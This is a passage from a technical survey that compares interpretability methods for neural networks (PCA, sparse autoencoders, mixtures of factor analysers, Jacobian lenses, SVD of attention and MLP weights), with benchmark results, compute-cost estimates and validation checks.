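The sampling also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. It draws coefficients from a Gaussian centred on zero, so half of them are negative, but the features of a standard SAE only have positive strengths. With four features, only one sample in 16 has all its coefficients positive. Negative coefficients are natural for PCA because activations vary on both sides of the mean. The result is good evidence for using a centred subspace when examples are available, but weak evidence that principal components are better units than SAE features.

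Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop the idea of one set of directions for the whole space. Their mixture of factor analysers (MFA) divides activations among thousands of overlapping regions. Within region $k$ it models an activation as

$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre, $W_k$ holds ten directions of local variation, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The covariance in each region is $W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is the diagonal covariance of the noise. The method is therefore close to running PCA separately in each region, except that it learns the regions at the same time, by gradient descent on 100 million activations. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ leaves the covariance unchanged, so here too the subspace is meaningful and its individual axes aren't.

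On the *MIB* city task, with each method at its best layer, MFA beat the better of PCA and SAE features by 4 to 14 points in every case. On multiple choice, it did slightly better than PCA in Gemma-2 and slightly worse in Llama-3.1. For *MIB*, Shafran and colleagues trained MFA on the benchmark's own training data, while the SAEs were trained on general text, so MFA's advantage over SAEs isn't purely due to geometry.

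Using only the centres gave almost the same results on cities in Gemma-2, but accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80% to 39%. A city's continent or country apparently determines which region its activation falls in, while variation within a region encodes the position of the right answer.

Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of an MFA decomposition was interpretable on average, compared with 29% for SAEs. The measure weights each part by its length, and an MFA decomposition has only two parts, the centre and the offset from it. If the centre has length 9 and the offset length 1, labelling the centre is enough to score 90%. The standards also differed, because a language model judged whether each SAE feature's description fitted the context, while for MFA offsets people judged whether nearby activations shared a theme. It is believable that MFA scores higher, but these differences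 make the size of the gap unfair to SAEs.

Steering towards MFA centres worked better than adding SAE features in most settings, and roughly doubled the median score in Gemma-2-2B. However, MFA still splits broad concepts such as emotion across several regions, which someone then has to group together. For 61% of the regions examined, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme.

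Curved shapes can do better still when a concept has a natural order. In *MAXBENCH*, a smooth curve through the average activations for the days of the week scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.79 for PCA. With some days withheld, the curve's score fell to 1.84. The method as it stands can't be applied to animals or countries, because they have no natural order.

### Learned hybrids

Several methods use a covariance or a Jacobian to improve a learned dictionary. The simplest is to whiten the activations before training. In the earlier example with two features 60 degrees apart, whitening gives every direction equal variance, so PCA has no preferred basis, but the sparsity penalty can still select one. Whitening also stops a few high-variance directions from dominating the reconstruction error. Without whitening, if three axes have variances of 100, 4 and 1, losing a tenth of the first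 axis's variance adds 10 to the error, while losing all of the other two adds only 5. However, whitening amplifies noise in low-variance directions as much as it amplifies features.

In two hybrids described earlier, Wang and colleagues initialized the SAE's directions inside the principal subspace, and Noroozi and colleagues trained the SAE on the live subspace. The Jacobian SAE method instead changes the training objective to account for later computation. It trains one SAE on a layer's input and another on its output, with a penalty on the Jacobian from the input features to the output features. The penalty encourages each input feature to affect only a few output features, which is also the aim of the Local Interaction Basis. Unlike that basis, the dictionaries can have more features than dimensions.

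One can also learn the subspaces themselves. Shafran and colleagues describe an unsupervised method by Huang and Hahn (2025) that divides the representation space into several subspaces. This suits concepts with several dimensions, but the available dimensions must be split among the subspaces, so the method, unlike an SAE, can't store more features than there are dimensions.

### Jacobian methods without a direct test

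There is a fair amount of direct evidence on PCA and SAEs, but it is mixed. None of the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, *MIB*, Karvonen and colleagues, or Appapogu and colleagues includes Jacobian singular vectors. Wu and colleagues tested two gradient methods for detection, which scored 0.426 and 0.246, both worse than guessing. But those methods trace a trained classifier's output back to individual tokens and don't produce a basis.

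The tests described earlier mostly compared each Jacobian method with closely related methods: Power Steering with MELBO and contrastive activation addition, the Local Interaction Basis with PCA, and the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses. The steering examples for the detached Jacobian included no comparison method. Noroozi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison with learned sparse dictionaries, but they test the live subspace as a whole rather than its singular vectors.

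These results don't establish that Power Steering beats SAEs. Power Steering beat contrastive activation addition, which is a difference of means, and differences of means beat SAE features in Wu and colleagues' tests, but the experiments used different models, behaviours and measures of success.

Sparse probing would compare these bases with learned dictionaries directly. One could express the same activations in principal components, Jacobian singular vectors and SAE features, then train probes limited to one or five coordinates from each. The test should also include a random rotation of the leading singular vectors within their span, to distinguish the usefulness of the subspace from that of its particular axes.

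## Which methods can be used without training

The least demanding methods take the SVD of a weight matrix without running any text through the model. For an attention head, this gives the singular vectors of a Jacobian that changes only in scale between prompts.

### An attention head's value-output matrix

At each position, an attention head takes a weighted sum of activations and multiplies it by a fixed matrix:

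$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{VO}\, h_j .$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, and $W_{VO}$ is the value-output matrix, the product of two of the head's weight matrices. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial h_j} = A_{ij}\,W_{VO} .$$

Attention scales all the singular values equally and does not change the singular vectors. The right singular vectors are the directions the head reads from the residual stream, and the left ones are the directions it writes to. This Jacobian leaves out how the head computes its attention weights. It also stops at the head's output, so a head may write strongly along a direction that no later layer uses.

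Singular vectors are orthogonal within a head but not necessarily across heads. The image half of CLIP ViT-L/14 has 384 heads with 64 pairs of singular vectors each, which gives 24,576 write directions in the residual stream. A single basis would give at most 1,024, one per dimension. However, many of the 24,576 directions may be near-duplicates.

### Labelling CLIP's heads without images

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied this SVD to CLIP, which maps images and texts into one shared space. Their method, SITH, labels each write direction with a few concepts:

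1. Project the singular vector into the shared space.
2. From a large list of concepts, pick the one whose text embedding has the largest inner product with the vector.
3. Fit nonnegative coefficients for the concepts picked so far and compute the remainder.
4. Pick another concept, scoring each by its inner product with the remainder plus $\lambda$ times its average similarity to the concepts already picked. Return to step 3 until there are $K$ concepts.

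The similarity term favours related labels. One vector in the last layer got the labels "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another, three layers earlier, got "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it seems to represent pairs. A singular vector's sign is arbitrary, so the opposite direction may need its own label.

A language model rated the coherence of the labels. SITH balanced coherence and accurate reconstruction better than the two alternatives tested, but its algorithm selects for coherence, so a high rating is weak evidence that the vectors are concepts. Editing the model is a better test. Gentile and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. They used a language model to pick out the singular vectors whose labels concerned backgrounds, then set those vectors' singular values to zero.

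| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of singular values deleted at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads deleted, chosen by TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Singular vectors deleted, chosen by SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the labels are informative about what the vectors do. Working with single vectors instead of whole heads added only 0.9 and 2.6 points. But SITH needs no activations, unlike TextSpan, an earlier method that labels heads using activations from a large set of images.

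Other edits had smaller effects. Suppressing vectors linked to nudity and violence increased how often unsafe images retrieved the matching safe text, from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 62.3%. Amplifying the vectors relevant to a classification task raised accuracy by at most one percentage point across three datasets.

SITH also depends on CLIP's shared space, which lets the text encoder label directions in the image encoder. In a language model, the unembedding can label directions near the output, but earlier layers need something like the J-lens.

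### MLP weights and trained masks

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, an ICML 2026 paper, takes the SVD of MLP weight matrices in the GPT-2 family. Its framework, Native Network Anatomy, treats each term of

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

as a unit in which $v_i$ detects an input pattern and $u_i$ carries the output. A second step measures each unit's direct effect on the model's predictions, which requires prompts even though the SVD doesn't. The paper reports finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate model, while staying faithful to the original weights.

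As with the detached Jacobian, exactness doesn't establish that the units are concepts, because any other orthonormal basis gives an equally exact sum.

MLPs are also harder to treat this way than attention heads, because a nonlinearity sits between their two matrices. In an ordinary MLP without gates, the Jacobian is

$$W_{\text{out}}\,D(h)\,W_{\text{in}},$$

where $D(h)$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes that changes with the input. Multiplying the two weight matrices without $D(h)$ can give a badly wrong answer. An MLP can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the product of its weight matrices is then $1-1=0$, although its slope is always $1$ or $-1$.

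Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, took the SVD of attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. Their method requires training, because it uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps some singular vectors and suppresses others. They trained the mask to match the original model's predictions on one task with as few vectors as possible. For the suppressed vectors in the value-output and MLP matrices, they fed in activations from a corrupted prompt instead of deleting the vectors.

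| Task | Singular vectors suppressed | Same prediction as the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 91% | 77% |
| Choosing a larger number | 95% | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 97% | 86% |

A few per cent of the vectors can therefore come fairly close to the original predictions on the pronoun task, but the claim that pruning had minimal impact doesn't hold for the number task. The learned masks also matched the original predictions much better than masks that kept the vectors with the largest singular values. This suggests singular values alone are a poor guide to which vectors matter for a task.

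In one attention head, the top singular vector mostly marked the first token of any text, while the seventh separated people's names from words for actions and the 28th responded to names. Brown similarly found that the top singular direction in image networks was systematically less interpretable. In one network, it tended to represent a fur-like texture common to many classes. Analyses of weight SVDs should therefore look well past the first few singular vectors.

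### What each method needs

The table uses the five grades from the introduction, which run from 1 (weights only) to 5 (iterative optimisation). "Backward passes" counts only passes through the model being studied.

| Method | Grade | Labels | Data | Backward passes | Scope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of weight matrices, including the unembedding | 1 | None | None | None | Whole model | Directions |
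| Activation PCA | 2 | None | General text | None | One layer, all prompts | Directions or subspace |
| Shared subspace across layers (GCCA) | 2 | None | Task prompts | None | One task | Subspace |
| Jacobian SVD, including Power Steering and image editing | 3 | None, or a mask for local edits | One prompt or image | Tens to hundreds | One prompt or image | Directions |
| Detached Jacobian | 3 | None | One prompt | One per output coordinate | One prompt | Directions and token lists |
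| Relation Jacobian | 3 | Examples of the relation | A few prompts | One per output coordinate, per example | One relation | One direction per concept |
| J-lens and R-lens | 3 | None | 10 to 1,000 prompts | One per output coordinate, per prompt | Whole model | Token list |
| Concept Lens | 3 | None | As for the lens, plus a text for each phrase | As for the lens | Whole model | Phrase list |
| SVD of the averaged Jacobian | 3 | None | As for the lens | As for the lens | Whole model | Subspace |
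| Local Interaction Basis | 3 | None | 0.5 to 10 million tokens for language models | One per next-layer feature, per sequence | Whole model | Directions |
| Empirical neural tangent kernel | 3 | None | Chosen inputs | One per output, per input | Chosen inputs | Scores for inputs |
| Class means, cross-covariance, discriminant analysis, LEACE | 4 | Yes | Labelled examples | None | One concept or task | Direction or subspace |
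| Logistic probe, recursive feature machine | 5 | Yes | Labelled examples | None | One concept | Directions |
| Distributed alignment search, masks over singular vectors | 5 | Task answers or a hypothesis | Pairs of prompts | Many | One variable or task | Directions |
| MELBO, exponential causal transcoding | 5 | None | One to a few dozen prompts | Hundreds to thousands | Those prompts | Directions |
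| Tuned lens | 5 | None | General text | None through the layers | Whole model | Token list |
| SAE, mixture of factor analysers | 5 | None | Tens to hundreds of millions of tokens | None | One layer, all prompts | Dictionary or regions |

The grades are a poor guide to how much compute a method needs. A class mean requires labels but only a few hundred forward passes, while an averaged Jacobian requires no labels but can take more compute than training an SAE.

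### The cost of an averaged Jacobian

Noroozi and colleagues' Jacobian for Gemma-2-2B shows how the cost adds up. With 1,000 prompts of 64 tokens and 2,304 output coordinates, the number of token-level backward computations is

$$1{,}000 \times 64 \times 2{,}304 \approx 147 \text{ million}.$$

Noroozi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 28.7 million tokens and compared them with public ones trained on about 30 million and 300 million tokens. These counts aren't directly comparable to the 147 million, because the Jacobian reuses each token 2,304 times, each time with a backward computation through the later layers. SAE training uses each token once, with a forward pass through the earlier layers and a backward pass through only the SAE.

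A rough unit for comparing compute is one token passing through one layer, forward or backward. Layer 12 has about 13 layers on each side. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that a backward pass without weight updates took about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. An SAE with 16,384 directions uses its dictionary of 38 million numbers once to encode and once to decode, which takes about as much arithmetic as one Gemma layer with 78 million weights. Training the SAE roughly triples that. Each SAE training token therefore takes about $13+3=16$ units, 13 to run the model up to layer 12 and 3 to train the SAE.

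| Computation at layer 12 | Tokens of text | Approximate units |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged Jacobian, 1,000 prompts | 64,000 | 1.9 billion |
| Averaged Jacobian, 100 prompts | 6,400 | 0.19 billion |
| SAE, short run | 28.7 million | 0.46 billion |
| SAE, long run | 300 million | 4.8 billion |

By this estimate, the full Jacobian took about four times as much arithmetic as the short SAE run and two fifths as much as the long one. The estimate ignores memory and how efficiently the hardware runs each job. It also covers only one layer. Covering more layers would favor the Jacobian, because a backward pass to layer 12 also yields the Jacobians of the later layers it goes through, while each layer needs its own SAE.

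### Batching and fewer prompts

Released implementations compute many output coordinates at once, which makes better use of the hardware but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters and 6,144 dimensions. Computing 64 coordinates at a time reduced the backward passes to 96 per prompt. The run used 250 prompts, split between two machines with eight H200 processors each, and took 18.6 hours, or about 300 processor-hours. For GPT-2 Medium, the engineering analysis estimated that a 1,000-prompt run would take about 6.7 hours on a single L4.

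Using fewer prompts reduces the computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10 prompts and improved only modestly with more. According to the documentation for Anthropic's code, *jacobian-lens*, a lens fitted on about 100 prompts is usable. In GPT-2 Medium, the estimation error fell as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy.

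Good token lists don't guarantee accurate singular vectors. The two halves of the Inkling data gave Jacobians with a median similarity of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. This kind of score depends mostly on the strongest directions, so weaker singular vectors could still differ between the halves. Anyone who wants to interpret the weaker vectors should compare them directly.

Random projections are cheaper still. *jspace-lenses* used 32 projections per prompt for a model with 3,584 dimensions, about a hundredth of the usual number of backward passes. If $g$ is a random vector with $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]=I$, then

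$$\mathbb{E}\left[g\,(g^\top J)\right] = J ,$$

and one backward pass from $g$ gives $g^\top J$. The price is noise. With fresh projections for each of 1,000 prompts, the relative error is at least about $\sqrt{3{,}584/32{,}000}$, or a third of the size of the matrix. That may leave the strongest singular vectors usable, but it is too noisy for a subspace that includes many weak ones.

Someone interested in only a few words doesn't need the full matrix. A word's J-lens vector is $J^\top u_w$, so starting the backward pass from $u_w$ gives each prompt's contribution to the vector. For 20 words in Gemma-2-2B, this takes 20 backward passes per prompt instead of 2,304. People have also published finished lenses, such as *jspace lenses*, which covers five open models.

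### Choosing a method for the task

The J-lens is the best starting point for inspecting one prompt if someone has already fitted a lens for the model. Reading an activation takes one forward pass and two matrix multiplications, and produces a list of words. The single-prompt Jacobian is more useful for finding ways to change the model's behaviour without naming a concept in advance. Power Steering does this with few passes, but someone has to read the steered outputs to find out what each vector does. The detached Jacobian splits a prediction into contributions from each input token.

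Reading concepts across a corpus requires directions that stay fixed between prompts. With the J-lens, scoring the whole vocabulary takes the most computation. According to calculations in the engineering analysis, a full readout in GPT-2 Medium adds 17% to the computation of a forward pass at one layer and 90% at five layers. Watching 1,000 chosen words at five layers adds less than 2%, because each word needs only one inner product. According to the same analysis, a softmax should not be applied to the chosen words alone, because their scores would then have to sum to 1. A monitor for violent words would therefore give one of them a high score even on a question about the weather.

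For a known concept with a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples, the difference of class means should be the first method to try. It needs no backward passes, and it had the best detection score in Wu and colleagues' tests. Concepts with several values need a subspace, and LEACE is a good choice when the aim is also to leave no information about the concept in the rest of the activation. If there are no labels but the concept has a one-token name, its J-lens vector is a reasonable substitute.

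The two approaches can also be combined. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the J-lens to describe directions found by other means. It uses gradient pursuit to write each direction as a sparse sum of J-lens vectors, and lists the tokens whose vectors have the highest and lowest inner products with the direction. These descriptions can reveal when a direction separates the labelled examples for the wrong reason. For instance, a supposed honesty direction might consist mainly of vectors for words about formal writing.

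Training is easiest to justify when the goal is to inventory unknown features. Unlike PCA or the averaged Jacobian, an SAE can return more directions than the space has dimensions, and public SAEs exist for some models, so the user may not have to train one. The singular vectors of attention heads are the most promising training-free alternative. SITH labels each of 4,096 write directions in its analysis of CLIP's last four layers. Doing the same for the middle layers of language models would still require a reliable way to label the vectors and a direct comparison with an SAE.

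### Checks before trusting a result

With any of these methods, the user should fit or choose the direction or subspace on one set of prompts and test it on another. For example, someone who tries 12 singular vectors and keeps the one that best changes refusals must make that choice without using the test prompts. If a concept has many values, the user should also hold out some of the values, since a subspace that separates 40 speakers may not separate others.

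A subspace also needs to be compared with random subspaces of the same dimension. If the test deletes or patches part of an activation, the subspace also needs to be compared with a subspace that captures the same amount of variance. A claim about individual vectors needs a comparison with random rotations of those vectors within their span.

A token list needs a different control. One can choose the expected words before looking at the list, then count how often they appear on matched prompts where the concept should be absent. The choice of test also matters, because a lens that predicts the next token poorly may still be good at finding unstated intermediate concepts. The original J-lens paper reports that, in Claude, the J-lens was the worst of three at predicting the next token but the best at finding these concepts. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens recovered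 the model's next token less well than its baseline at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing $J$ with $J+\lambda I$ improved next-token agreement, as expected, since it moves the J-lens towards the logit lens. A separate test is needed to see whether it also helps with intermediate concepts.

The code also needs checking. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong implementations that all produced plausible numbers and sensible tokens. Only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. The GPT-2 replication used two other checks. One set $J$ to the identity, which should reproduce the logit lens exactly, and the other compared the computed derivatives with the effects of small perturbations.

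Showing that the model uses a direction requires intervening on that direction in held-out prompts and comparing the result with a control, a random perturbation with an equally large downstream effect. Swapping one value of the concept for another is more informative than deleting the concept, because researchers can predict the specific new answer a swap should produce.
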